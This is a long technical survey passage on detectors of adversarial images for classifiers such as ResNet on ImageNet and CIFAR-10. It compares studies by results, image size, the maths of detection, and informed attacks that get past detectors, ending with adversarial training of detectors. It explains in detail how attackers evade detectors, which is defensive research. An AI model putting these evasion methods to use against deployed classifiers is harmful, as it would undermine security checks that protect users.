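Training ResNet-152 to recognise four attacks at once reduced its performance only slightly. Its results are far better than the 70% detection rate and 40% false alarm rate that Carlini and Wagner measured on CIFAR-10. But if attacks were rare, most of the images it flagged would be clean.

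Ozbulak and colleagues offer three explanations for their success: they used a massive amount of data, attacks leave more distinctive patterns in ImageNet pictures, and larger networks are better at recognising those patterns. They didn't run the same detectors on MNIST or CIFAR-10, so the experiment can't separate these causes from one another or from the change of attack.

### The number of images

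The single-attack detectors trained on 47,500 photographs, slightly fewer than the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set. Each photograph had one adversarial version, as in the earlier experiments. So the number of images can't explain why these runs succeeded where the CIFAR-10 detectors had failed. An ImageNet photograph contains far more pixels, but that is a difference in image size.

Ozbulak and colleagues say that training on less data gave inconsistent results, but they don't give the sizes of the smaller sets or the scores. Other detectors succeeded with much less data. Metzen and colleagues used 10,000 training photographs for their ImageNet experiment, and Li and Li used only 2,000 adversarial images. Both detectors used features that a trained classifier had already extracted, which may have reduced how much they had to learn.

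In *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Thakur, Ding and Li (2020) retrained a classifier on Tiny-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with 200 classes and 500 training images of 64 × 64 pixels in each. They used the 100,000 original training images and added between 25,000 and 100,000 adversarial ones. They made the adversarial images with GAP, an attack that trains a network to produce one pattern of noise for all pictures.

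| Adversarial images added | Accuracy on adversarial images | Share fooled by a new attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 66% | 22% |
| 75,000 | 66% | 23% |
| 50,000 | 66% | 22% |
| 25,000 | 65% | 24% |

Before retraining, the attack fooled the classifier on 92% of images. Retraining on a quarter of the adversarial data gave nearly the full benefit. The amount of data mattered more on CIFAR-10, where a new attack still fooled the classifier 26% of the time after training on 9,000 adversarial images, compared with 13% after training on 50,000.

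But Thakur and colleagues gave adversarial images their correct labels, so their method is adversarial training rather than adversarial retraining. They propose estimating each label by finding the original images closest to the altered one, and allow for a new class only for "fooling images" that resemble no real picture. Their result also depends on the attack, since a network can probably learn one shared noise pattern from fewer examples than it needs to learn changes computed separately for each image. The study therefore doesn't contradict Ozbulak and colleagues on how much data a detector needs.

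The Tiny-ImageNet experiment by Thakur and colleagues shows that a classifier's accuracy on stored adversarial images may reveal little about how well it resists a new attack. After training on DeepFool images, the classifier labelled 71% of test images from that attack correctly, almost the same as its accuracy on genuine images. But when they ran DeepFool against the retrained classifier, the attack fooled it on 99% of images. Retraining on Carlini and Wagner's attack failed in the same way. A detector might not fail as badly, but only a new attack on the detector would show whether it does.

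### The size of the images

To isolate the effect of image size, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, tested their detector on copies of ImageNet reduced to 32, 64 and 128 pixels on each side, keeping the number of images and classes the same. The detector uses a Fourier transform to measure how much fine and coarse detail each colour channel contains, then passes the result to a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees.

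The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with the share of flagged images that are adversarial. With equal numbers of genuine and adversarial images, random guessing scores about 50. PGD is the iterative gradient method with a random starting point.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 32 pixels | ImageNet, 32 pixels | ImageNet, 64 pixels | ImageNet, 128 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 98 | 90 | 93 | 93 |
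| Iterative gradient sign | 96 | 79 | 84 | 91 |
| PGD | 95 | 79 | 83 | 91 |
| DeepFool | 49 | 48 | 51 | 49 |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 54 | 51 | 52 | 54 |

Larger images made the iterative gradient attacks considerably easier to detect, which supports Ozbulak and colleagues. Larger images did not make it easier to detect the attacks that look for the smallest successful change, including the attack behind the 2017 dismissal. The detector performed close to chance on these attacks at every image size.

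The table is also evidence against the idea that ImageNet pictures always give more distinctive patterns. At 32 pixels, the gradient attacks were much harder to detect on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and they were still harder to detect at 128 pixels. These scores come from a detector that uses only the image. When Lorenz and colleagues also gave it the classifier's inner layers, it scored above 98 on the gradient attacks at all three ImageNet sizes, but stayed near 50 on Carlini and Wagner's attack.

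Attack strength affected detection more than image size did. Lorenz and colleagues also used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks run one after another. On 128-pixel images, the image-only detector had an F1 score of 86 when the attack could change pixel values by up to eight steps on the 8-bit scale. With a limit of one step, the score fell to 52, although the attack still fooled the classifier every time.

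These detectors were much simpler than ResNet-152 and were trained on a small sample of images, so a large network might find patterns that they missed. The DeepFool results of Metzen and colleagues and of Li and Li suggest that trained detectors can catch some nearly minimal changes on ImageNet. Ozbulak and colleagues could have tested this more directly by running Carlini and Wagner's full attack, which searches for the smallest distortion.

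A detector can also process the image first to bring out the traces of an attack. Lorenz, Durall and Keuper (2024) did this in *Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds* with a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise in steps. They turned each image into noise, reconstructed it and trained a binary classifier on the reconstructions. They report that the classifier effectively separated attacked images from genuine ones in tests on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet pictures of several sizes, so the method wasn't limited to large pictures.

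### Distinctive patterns

Ozbulak and colleagues illustrate their explanation with maps of the changes that the four attacks made to ImageNet pictures. They show no such maps for MNIST or CIFAR-10, and they don't measure how distinctive the changes are. Their main evidence that ImageNet changes are more distinctive is therefore the detectors' success, which could have other causes.

Some independent evidence suggests that adversarial changes leave only a faint trace on CIFAR-10. *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared the averages and spreads of values inside a ResNet-18 for genuine, adversarial and randomly noisy images. With changes of up to 16 steps on the 8-bit scale, the adversarial images were about as far from the genuine ones by these measures as the noisy images. Yet the adversarial changes reduced accuracy from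 94% to zero, while noise of the same size reduced it only to 86.6%.

This fits the idea that small adversarial images don't stand out much, but Zhang and colleagues made no comparison with ImageNet. A small difference in averages also doesn't rule out detection, because a detector can use the arrangement of the changes. On CIFAR-10, the Fourier detector easily detected gradient attacks. Ozbulak and colleagues suggest studying what their detectors learned, which would be the natural way to check the explanation.

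### Network size and pretraining

The clearest evidence in the 2020 experiment comes from comparing the networks. All five detectors were pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on the same images, but their accuracy on cross-entropy images ranged from 59% for AlexNet to 95% for ResNet-152.

Large images alone were not enough for reliable detection. AlexNet, a weak network, had a detection rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 26% against the multi-target attack on ImageNet. This was about as bad as the 81% and 28% that Carlini and Wagner's version of the detector inside the classifier had reached on CIFAR-10, even though AlexNet was pretrained and had larger images.

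Ozbulak and colleagues attribute the differences to the complexity of the convolutional layers. Depth can't be the whole explanation, since VGG-16 has fewer layers than ResNet-18 but outperformed it on every attack. The networks also differ in width and in how they connect their layers, and the experiment didn't vary these features separately.

Ozbulak and colleagues did not train any detector from random weights, so how much pretraining helped is unknown. Each of their detectors had already learned general features from about 1.28 million labelled photographs. A detector without this pretraining might need many more adversarial examples or might not learn the task at all. Carlini and Wagner describe no pretraining for the pixel-based detectors they rebuilt for CIFAR-10.

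A fairer comparison would be to train ResNet-152 on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet pictures reduced to 32 pixels, using the same attack for both. Repeating the ImageNet run from random weights and with fewer images would then show how much pretraining and the number of images matter.

### Weaknesses of the evaluation

Ozbulak and colleagues tried several training settings for each network and reported the one with the highest accuracy on the test set. They should have used separate images to choose the setting. This probably raised the reported accuracy only slightly. With 5,000 test images and an accuracy of 98%, chance typically moves a score by about 0.2 percentage points, so picking the best of a few settings can't explain the gap between ImageNet and CIFAR-10. But reporting only the best setting hides how often training failed, which matters because Gong and colleagues had already had problems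 with failed runs.

The data split is another weakness of the mixed runs. The paper says the split preserved class proportions, but not whether it kept each photograph and its four adversarial versions together. If the split was otherwise random, almost every adversarial test image had another version of the same photograph in the training set.

The extra genuine images also had no adversarial versions. A detector that could only tell the two collections apart could accept every ImageNet-10K picture and flag every image taken or made from the validation set. It would be right about 350,000 of the 400,000 images, or 87.5%, without recognising any adversarial changes.

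ResNet-152 must have learned more than this shortcut. The shortcut would misclassify every unaltered validation photograph, and these made up a quarter of the genuine images. ResNet-152 flagged only 1% of the genuine images as adversarial, so it flagged at most about 4% of the validation photographs. The single-attack runs used neither the extra collection nor an unclear split, and their results were similar. These flaws make the exact scores less certain, but they don't account for the main result.

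A subtler clue could have affected both sets of runs. Ordinary image files store each value as one of 256 levels, but an attack produces values in between. The paper doesn't mention rounding the adversarial images before giving them to the detector. Without rounding, a detector could learn to recognise the in-between values, which would disappear when an attacker saved the image as an ordinary file.

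More importantly, Ozbulak and colleagues tested every detector only on the kinds of attack it had been trained on. They could have tested each single-attack detector on images from the other three attacks, as Metzen and colleagues had done in their ImageNet experiment. All the adversarial images also came from one classifier, ResNet-50, so the results don't show whether the detectors had learned something general or only the patterns that the four attacks produce on that classifier.

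They also didn't test the extra class on ImageNet, although they present their work as a return to adversarial retraining in general. A network with an extra class would have to distinguish 1,000 kinds of object while also recognising tampering. The success of a network that only has to choose between genuine and adversarial doesn't show that one network could do both, or how much accuracy it would lose on genuine photographs.

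Most importantly, nobody in this experiment tried to fool a detector. Ozbulak and colleagues contrast their success with the findings of Carlini and Wagner, but the two studies partly tested different things. The binary detector on MNIST had also stopped an uninformed attacker before it failed against an informed one. An informed attacker could combine any of the ImageNet detectors with ResNet-50 in the same way.

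Larger images could even make that attack easier. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) describes attacks on a different kind of detector, which flags pictures unlike those a classifier has learned. The same CIFAR pictures were harder to alter successfully at 32 × 32 pixels than when enlarged to 384 × 384, plausibly because the attacker had fewer pixels to work with. Larger images may therefore also give an attacker more ways to hide the patterns that helped Ozbulak and colleagues' detectors. Their experiment didn't measure how much extra distortion hiding those patterns would take.

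## Large-image detectors facing informed attackers, 2017 to 2026

No one has tested the ImageNet detectors of Ozbulak and colleagues against an attacker who knew about them. Only a few researchers have tested any large-image detector this way. *SafetyNet* (Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth, 2017) did so most directly, testing two kinds of detector on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Later detectors scored better on ImageNet, but their developers tried informed attacks only on small images.

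### What extra pixels do for each side

Many ImageNet networks take a 224 × 224 colour crop, which has 150,528 values, 192 times as many as an MNIST digit. An L2 distortion $D$ spread evenly over $n$ values changes each value by $D/\sqrt{n}$. The table uses $D = 2.05$, the mean distance that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed on MNIST without a detector.

| Dataset | Values per image | Change per value | In steps on the 8-bit scale |
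|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.073 | 19 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.037 | 9 |
| ImageNet crop | 150,528 | 0.005 | 1.3 |

A fainter change per value doesn't have to be harder to detect, because a detector can add up evidence from many values. Suppose an attack shifts every value by $\delta$ in a pattern the detector has learned, and ordinary variation adds independent noise with standard deviation $s$ to each value. Summed over the pattern, the shift is $n\delta$ and the noise has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{n}$. The detector's signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

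$$\frac{n\delta}{s\sqrt{n}} = \frac{\delta\sqrt{n}}{s} = \frac{D}{s}.$$

In this simple model, moving from MNIST to ImageNet makes the ratio about 14 times as large if $\delta$ stays the same, but doesn't change it if the attacker's total L2 distortion, $D$, stays the same. Extra pixels therefore help the detector only if $D$ grows with them.

Attacks seem to need somewhat more total distortion on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner's mean distances in 2016 were 0.96 on ImageNet and 0.33 on CIFAR-10. In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) looked for the smallest L-infinity limit at which almost every attack succeeded, and chose eight pixel-value steps for CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet. Those limits allow L2 distortions of up to 1.7 on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 on ImageNet. By these figures, the detector's ratio would be two or three times as large on ImageNet, far less than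 the pixel count suggests. Pixels in a photograph are also not independent, because neighbouring pixels are alike, and this makes fine speckle easier to spot and smooth changes harder to spot.

Extra pixels also give an informed attacker more ways to change the classifier's label without changing the detector's score. For a small change, each network's output depends mainly on how far the image moves along that network's gradient. If $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, the attacker can change the label without moving along the detector's gradient, using a distortion $1/\sqrt{1-c^2}$ times as large as he would need with no detector. The distortion is 15% larger when $c$ is 0.5 and 129% larger when $c$ is 0.9.

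Two random directions in $n$ dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.036 for MNIST and 0.003 for an ImageNet crop. If the classifier's and detector's gradients were random, evading the detector would barely weaken an attack on the classifier on either dataset. But a detector learns from the changes that attacks make, and those changes follow the classifier's gradient, so the two gradients may be well aligned. The number of pixels doesn't determine how well they align, so this can only be measured by attacking a trained detector.

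### The same detectors on small and large images

Lu and colleagues wanted a detector whose gradients would be nearly useless to an attacker. SafetyNet reads a late layer of the classifier and reduces each unit's output to one of two or four levels. This gives every image a coarse code $\mathbf{c}$. A support vector machine then compares the code with the codes $\mathbf{c}_i$ of stored genuine and adversarial examples:

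$$f(\mathbf{c}) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\mathbf{c}-\mathbf{c}_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) + b.$$

Here $y_i$ marks a stored example as genuine or adversarial, $\alpha_i$ is its weight, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ sets how similar two codes must be to count toward the score. When $\sigma$ is small, the score is nearly flat except very close to a stored code. A small change to the pixels often leaves the code unchanged, so the gradient gives an attacker little guidance.

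Against uninformed attackers, SafetyNet did about as well as the detector of Metzen and colleagues on attacks it had trained on, and better on others. Lu and colleagues then ran informed attacks on both designs. The table gives the share of attacked images that the classifier got wrong and the detector missed.

| Informed attack | SafetyNet, CIFAR-10 | SafetyNet, ImageNet | Metzen's design, CIFAR-10 | Metzen's design, ImageNet |
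|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 20% | 25% | 21% | 71% |
| L2 | 19% | 26% | 12% | 36% |
| Fast gradient sign | 7% | 13% | 2% | 21% |
| DeepFool | 22% | 45% | 96% | 100% |

All four attacks succeeded more often on ImageNet, against both detectors. The gap was usually wider for Metzen's design, which is the closer of the two to the detectors of Ozbulak and colleagues. If larger images protected detectors against informed attackers, the attacks should have succeeded less often on ImageNet.

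However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of image size, because the CIFAR-10 classifier was a 32-layer residual network with 10 classes and the ImageNet classifier was VGG19 with 1,000. Among 1,000 classes, a wrong label is often very close to the right one, and DeepFool targets the nearest. Lu and colleagues also ran a version of DeepFool that had to reach a label outside the classifier's original top five. Its success rate on ImageNet was 30% against SafetyNet and 42% against Metzen's design, compared with 45% and 100% for the standard version. Similar classes therefore explain a good part of the difference. The summary figures also omit L2 distances and the detectors' false alarm rates, so they can't be compared with the 34% increase in distance that Carlini and Wagner measured for Metzen's design on CIFAR-10.

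Lu and colleagues also tried a check that rejects an image when the classifier is unsure of its label. On ImageNet, it rejects an image if the second most likely class has more than half the probability of the first. The share of DeepFool images that got past SafetyNet fell from 45% to 2%, because DeepFool stops just beyond the class boundary, where the classifier is unsure. The L0 attack, which ended with more confident labels, still succeeded 23% of the time. The check also rejected 11% of genuine ImageNet pictures. The attacks targeted the classifier and the detector but not this check, so a fully informed attacker might do better. Lu and colleagues expect that pushing for a more confident label would make the code more abnormal and so easier to detect.

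SafetyNet's reported results may overstate its robustness. To get usable gradients, the attackers had to replace the coarse coding with a smooth approximation and enlarge $\sigma$, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this can misrepresent the real detector badly. An attack on a poor approximation can fail even if many undetected adversarial images exist. Lu and colleagues also argue that the search is intractable because the images that produce a required code may form several disconnected regions, which makes the optimisation problem non-convex. But finding an adversarial example for an ordinary deep network is also a non-convex problem, and attackers do it routinely, so non-convexity alone does not show that the search is intractable.

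The SafetyNet paper describes one application to larger images, a system that checks whether a colour picture and its depth map show a real scene. The attacker could alter only the depth map. With no attack, the system accepted 9.7% of fake scenes and its detector rejected 9.4% of real ones. An informed attack raised the share of accepted fakes to 16.3% with SafetyNet, compared with 26.3% with Metzen's design and 32.8% with no detector. An attacker who can try several fakes would get one through fairly soon at any of these rates.

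### Adding noise to test a label

Roth and colleagues used a different cue. They add random noise to an image and see whether the classifier's logits drift towards another class. If the classifier labels image $x$ as $y$, write $f_y$ and $f_z$ for the logits of $y$ and some other class $z$. The test measures

$$g_{y,z}(x,\eta) = \big[f_z(x+\eta) - f_y(x+\eta)\big] - \big[f_z(x) - f_y(x)\big],$$

where $\eta$ is the noise. It averages this over many noise samples, standardises it against what happens with genuine images, and flags $x$ if the result exceeds a threshold for any $z$. Noise should not push a genuine picture of a cat towards any particular class. If an attack has made the classifier label the cat a truck, noise partly undoes the attack and the logit for "cat" recovers. Roth and colleagues found that adversarial images sit in narrow cones surrounded by the true class.

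The basic test doesn't train a network on adversarial images, but like adversarial retraining, it assumes that attacks leave a trace an attacker can't remove. Hosseini, who had earlier proposed the NULL label, tested that assumption with Kannan and Poovendran in *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019). They also turned the basic test into a trained detector, a small network that takes the logits with and without noise as input and classifies the image as adversarial or not.

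| Detector and tester | Dataset | Attacker | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise test, Roth and colleagues | ImageNet | uninformed | 99.6–99.9% | 0.3–1.9% |
| Noise test, Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | uninformed | 93.8–99.1% | 0.2–1.4% |
| Noise test, Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | informed | 71.4–81.3% | 2.8–4.5% |
| Noise test, Hosseini and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | informed | at most 2.2% | 5% |
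| Trained detector, Hosseini and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | informed | at most 1.6% | 5% |

The ImageNet results are better than those of Ozbulak and colleagues. With VGG16 as the classifier, the test detected 99.9% of adversarial images and wrongly flagged 0.3% of genuine ones. If one image in a thousand were adversarial, about a quarter of the images it flagged would be adversarial, compared with about 9% for a detector with rates of 97% and 1%. The test detected a larger share of adversarial images on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, even though the attack could change pixel values by only two steps, a quarter of the CIFAR-10 limit. But with the best CIFAR-10 classifier, the test still detected 99.1% of adversarial images and wrongly flagged 0.2% of genuine ones, so the choice of network mattered at least as much as the dataset.

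Roth and colleagues ran their informed attack only on CIFAR-10 because of the computation it required. The attack averaged its loss over 100 noisy copies of the image to find changes that would keep the wrong label under noise. Hosseini and colleagues ran a version of this attack with 10 copies, and the noise test still caught 49% to 88% of the resulting images at a 5% false alarm rate, depending on the strength of the noise.

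They then improved the attack's objective so that it searched for images whose logits, with and without noise, resembled those of genuine images from the target class. The limit stayed at eight steps per value, but detection rates fell sharply. A rate of 2.2% is worse than chance, because a detector that flagged 5% of all images at random would catch 5% of the adversarial ones. These detectors flagged attacked images less often than genuine ones.

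The trained detector had done better than the noise test against ordinary attacks. With noise of moderate strength, it caught 99.9% of images from an attack using Carlini and Wagner's loss at a false alarm rate of 1%, while the noise test caught 96.6%. This advantage did not help against an attacker who knew what the detector measured. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) mentions another attack on the noise test by other researchers, who blamed the common misconception that a test built for certain adversarial examples will work for all of them.

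None of this shows directly what would happen on ImageNet. An attacker could adjust 49 times as many pixel values as on CIFAR-10, but the classifier has 1,000 logits instead of 10. The detector of Hosseini and colleagues uses two sets of logits, so it takes in 20 numbers on CIFAR-10 and would take in 2,000 on ImageNet. The attacker would then have about 75 pixel values for each number he had to imitate, down from 154. This count is crude because he doesn't have to imitate every number exactly, but it suggests that larger images don't only help the attacker.

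### A detector with a secret key and a proof

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) reports strong results on ImageNet and claims the first rigorous guarantees for detection. Its detector compares an image's embedding, the list of features that the classifier computes before choosing a label, with a copy of the image in which every pixel value is rounded to a prime number. For example, the detector scales a value of 0.38 up to 38, then rounds it down to 37 or up to 41, depending on a secret bit for that position.

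An attack should move the image close to images of the wrong class in the embedding but hardly move it in the rounded space. The detector therefore finds the image's neighbours in each space and computes the Gromov–Wasserstein distance between the two sets. This measures how much the distances within one set differ from those within the other when the points are matched as well as possible. The detector repeats the comparison with a fixed set of cluster centres. With two related scores, this gives six numbers per image, which a support vector machine trained on genuine and adversarial examples uses to decide whether the image is adversarial.

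The results below are for ImageNet, with ResNet-18 as the classifier. The false alarm rates are estimates from the precision and recall that Kaul and colleagues report, assuming equal numbers of genuine and adversarial images.

| Attack | Accuracy | AUROC | Detection rate | Estimated false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 95.6% | 0.98 | 93% | near 0% |
| Square | 96.7% | 0.97 | 96% | 2% |
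| Patch | 96.2% | 0.99 | 95% | 4% |
| AdvAD | 97.6% | 0.99 | 96% | 1% |
| PGN | 96.3% | 0.98 | 97% | 6% |
| BSR | 97.8% | 0.99 | 96% | 3% |

The attacks vary more than those of Ozbulak and colleagues, but all six attackers were uninformed. Square searches at random without gradients, Patch puts a conspicuous sticker on the picture, and AdvAD makes very small changes through a step-by-step process modelled on diffusion.

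Kaul and colleagues tested informed attackers on CIFAR-10 and on two datasets of 28 × 28 greyscale images, one of clothing and one of Japanese characters. The detector's accuracy fell to between 84% and 90%. These attackers were weaker than the fully informed attackers of Carlini and Wagner because they knew the classifier and the detector's design but not the secret bits. They averaged over guesses of those bits instead.

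Their objective was also poor. It rewarded a wrong label but penalised moving the embedding away from that of the original image, and these aims conflict because the classifier computes its label from the embedding. The attack of Hosseini and colleagues avoided this kind of conflict by imitating genuine images of the *wrong* class. Nobody has reported trying that against this detector, or trying to lower the detector's score directly. An accuracy of 84% is therefore an upper estimate of what the detector would achieve against a better attack.

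A secret key is a legitimate defence if an attacker needs it, but these secret bits hide very little. Kaul and colleagues scale values by $10^k$ before rounding. For $k = 4$, the gap between neighbouring primes is at most 36, so a secret bit changes a pixel value by at most 0.0036, less than one step on the 8-bit scale. An attacker who guesses every bit wrong still gets nearly the same picture.

The same arithmetic raises doubts about the role of the primes. Accuracy stayed at about 95% for every $k$ from 3 to 8. At $k = 8$, rounding changes a value by at most about two millionths, so the detector would be comparing the embedding with practically the original pixels. Yet Kaul and colleagues report that accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 62% when they replaced the primes with evenly spaced levels, which is hard to reconcile with rounding that barely changes the image.

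### What the proof covers

The central theorem concerns the gap $\tau$ between the Gromov–Wasserstein distances of genuine and adversarial images. With high probability, the gap is at least

$$\tau = \Omega(d\,\sigma^2\varepsilon^2) - O(R^2).$$

Here $d$ is the number of values in the image, $\varepsilon$ is the L-infinity size of the attack, $\sigma$ reflects how strongly the embedding responds to changes in the pixels, and $R$ is the radius of a genuine image's neighbourhood in the rounded space. $\Omega$ means "at least in proportion to" and $O$ means "at most in proportion to".

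Larger images do not necessarily make attacks easier to detect, even though the first term grows with $d$. The product $d\varepsilon^2$ is the square of the largest L2 distortion the attacker may use, so for a fixed L2 distortion the first term doesn't grow, just as in the simple model of a detector that adds up pixels. The bound that Kaul and colleagues prove for $R$ also includes fluctuations from the secret bits that grow with $\sqrt{d}$. The second term can therefore grow in proportion to $d$ as well, so the gap may not widen.

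The theorem also sets $\tau$ to zero whenever the bounds for genuine and adversarial images overlap, and then it guarantees nothing. It assumes that the embedding responds to the attack in a regular way, which an informed attacker would try to prevent. It covers only the neighbourhoods of nearby images, while the tested detector also uses the cluster centres. On CIFAR-10, either set of measurements alone gave accuracies of roughly 65% to 83%, compared with 97% to 98% for both together. Kaul and colleagues describe the guarantees as local and dependent on explicit assumptions. The proof gives conditions under which a threshold on one distance would work, but it doesn't show that every adversarial example meets them, or that the support vector machine would catch the ones that do.

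### From CIFAR-10 to larger images

Kaul and colleagues also tested older detectors on both datasets, which gives some evidence on whether CIFAR-10 results carry over to ImageNet. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's features lie from those of genuine training images. Against PGD, its accuracy fell from 91.7% on CIFAR-10 to 50% on ImageNet, where it flagged every image. A badly chosen threshold can't be the only cause, because its AUROC on ImageNet was 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Feature squeezing, which checks whether smoothing an image changes the classifier's output, fell from 74.4% to 68.9%. MagNet, which checks how well a network trained on genuine images can reconstruct the input, rose from 81.9% to 91.0%.

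Researchers who propose a new detector have little reason to tune its rivals, so poor tuning may partly explain the rivals' low scores. Still, a detector's score on small images was a poor predictor of its score on large ones, which could be higher or lower. In 2021, Lorenz and colleagues had similarly found that higher resolution helped their Fourier detector against iterative gradient attacks but not against attacks that search for the smallest change that fools the classifier.

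Against PGD, the detector of Kaul and colleagues was about two percentage points less accurate on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy fell further, to between 83% and 91%, on photographs from three other collections, where the attacks targeted LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-2.7B-VL, two models that process both images and text. The attackers in those tests were also uninformed.

### Detection where nobody attacks

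In some uses there is no attacker who could adapt. Particle physicists, for example, train classifiers on simulated collisions and then apply them to real ones. They check the simulation by comparing the distribution of each measured quantity, and the correlations between pairs of quantities, with those in real data. In *Shapes are not enough*, Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026) asked how badly a simulation could mislead a classifier while passing those checks.

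One attack alters simulated events but keeps the distributions and correlations almost unchanged. One of the two test tasks was to pick out events that contain a Higgs boson, using 30 measured quantities per event. The attack changed the classifier's answer for 89% of events. About 70% of the altered events made on one network still worked on others with the same design but different starting weights.

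Bechtle and colleagues then trained a binary detector on genuine and altered events. After the detector removed the events it recognised as altered, only 5% to 8% of altered events from other networks still fooled the classifier. They use this remaining share to estimate an upper bound on the classifier's hidden uncertainty. They had first tried attackers with full knowledge of the network and found it very hard to build a network that resists them. They reasonably set that case aside, because errors in a simulation do not depend on the network later used to classify its events.

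In a second task, distinguishing two kinds of particle jet, some unaltered simulated events set off false alarms in two, three or four of ten training runs. This is more often than chance would explain, so those events may share some structure with the altered ones. Bechtle and colleagues then applied the detectors, trained only on simulated events, to real collisions from the CMS experiment at CERN. Even at a strict threshold, the detectors accepted about 80% of both real and simulated events. The researchers infer that adversarial-looking events probably can't fully explain why classifiers often do worse on real data than on simulations.

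A false alarm rate of around 20% would make a security filter unusable, but it matters less when physicists are comparing two groups of events. The problem Gong and colleagues met in 2017 remains. A real flaw in a simulation may look nothing like the changes the detector learned from, and the detector would then miss it even if no one was trying to evade it.

Bechtle and colleagues also ran the method on a toy dataset with only two quantities per event. The attack changed 35% of the classifier's answers, and the detector caught 57% of the altered events while wrongly flagging 21% of the genuine ones. They attributed the low attack and detection rates to the small number of dimensions, which fits the idea that extra dimensions help both the attacker and the detector.

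## Detectors trained against informed attackers, 2017 to 2026

The detectors that Carlini and Wagner defeated in 2017 were trained on a fixed set of adversarial images that fooled the classifier but were not designed to evade the detector. An obvious fix is to attack the detector during training, train it to recognise the images it missed, and repeat. Metzen and colleagues had tried a version of this on CIFAR-10 with their dynamic adversary.

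Detectors for large images also need defending against informed attackers. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues retested a detector that Hu and colleagues had proposed for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The detector flags an image if random noise changes the classifier's output too much, or if an attack needs too many steps to change the label, and it uses no network trained on adversarial images. Tramèr and colleagues made adversarial images that the classifier labelled with high confidence and that noise hardly affected. They then moved these images back towards the originals until a few steps were enough to change the label. The attack cut the ImageNet classifier's accuracy to below 1%, and the detector flagged none of the images.

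### Training as a min-max problem

Let $D_\theta(x)$ be a detector's estimate of the probability that image $x$ is adversarial, where $\theta$ stands for its weights. Let $L$ be its loss, with label 1 for adversarial and 0 for genuine. Training against an informed attacker then means solving

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(D_\theta(x), 0\big) \;+ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon,\; C(x+\delta) \neq y} L\big(D_\theta(x+\delta), 1\big)\Big].$$

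The maximum represents the attacker, who considers all changes of size $\epsilon$ or less that make the classifier $C$ give a wrong label, and looks for the one that makes the image look most genuine to the detector. The defender handles the minimum by adjusting the detector's weights so that even this image gets a high score.

Nobody can find the exact maximum for a deep network, so training uses a gradient attack to approximate it. One round goes as follows:

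1. Take a small batch of genuine images.
2. Hold the weights of both networks fixed and attack each image, for example with 40 small gradient steps, aiming for a wrong label and a low detector score.
3. Add the detector's loss on the unaltered images to its loss on the attacked ones.
4. Hold the images fixed and change the detector's weights slightly to reduce the total.
5. Discard the attacked images and start again with the next batch.

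Suppose the detector gives one altered image a probability of 0.9 of being adversarial, so its cross-entropy loss is $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.11$. The attack finds another change that still fools the classifier but lowers the probability to 0.2, which raises the loss to 1.61. The weight update might then raise the probability to 0.3. In the next round, the attacker has to search again against a slightly different detector.

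With 40 attack steps, this procedure needs 42 gradient computations per batch, while training on stored images needs two, so it takes roughly 20 times as long. The result also depends on the attack used in step 2, because a detector can learn to stop a weak attack without stopping a better one. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, therefore insist that whenever a defence changes, it must be tested again with an attack designed with knowledge of the new version.

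### One detector per class

*Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training* (Yin, Rohde and Kolouri, 2019; also titled *GAT*) splits the detector into one binary network per class. If the classifier labels an image "dog", only the dog detector decides whether to accept it. An attacker who wants that label therefore has to fool both the classifier and the dog detector.

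Write $h_k(x)$ for the detector's estimate of the probability that $x$ is a genuine image of class $k$, so that a *low* score now means rejection. The training objective is

$$\min_{\theta_k} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \notin k}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(h_k(x+\delta), 0\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{x \in k}\Big[L\big(h_k(x), 1\big)\Big].$$

The objective is asymmetrical because the attack alters only images from other classes. The dog detector is trained on unaltered images of dogs, and on images of cats, trucks and other things that the attack has altered to raise the detector's score.

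The objective also drops the requirement that the altered image fool the classifier. This gives the attacker more changes to choose from, so the detector trains against an attacker at least as strong as the one it will meet, which must fool both models. The attack in each round is simpler too, because it needs only the detector's gradients.

Like the 2017 binary detector, each $h_k$ is a separate network with a yes-or-no output, trained on genuine and attacked images. Gong and colleagues' detector had to recognise tampering of any kind, whereas the $h_k$ for dogs only has to tell dogs from everything else, including altered images of other things. It isn't trained to reject a slightly altered dog that the classifier still labels "dog", and it doesn't depend on attacks leaving a common trace.

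Yin and colleagues first attacked the detectors on their own. The table gives the range of AUROC scores.

| Detectors | Largest change per value, 0–255 scale | AUROC under attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all ten classes | 77 | 0.994–0.9997 |
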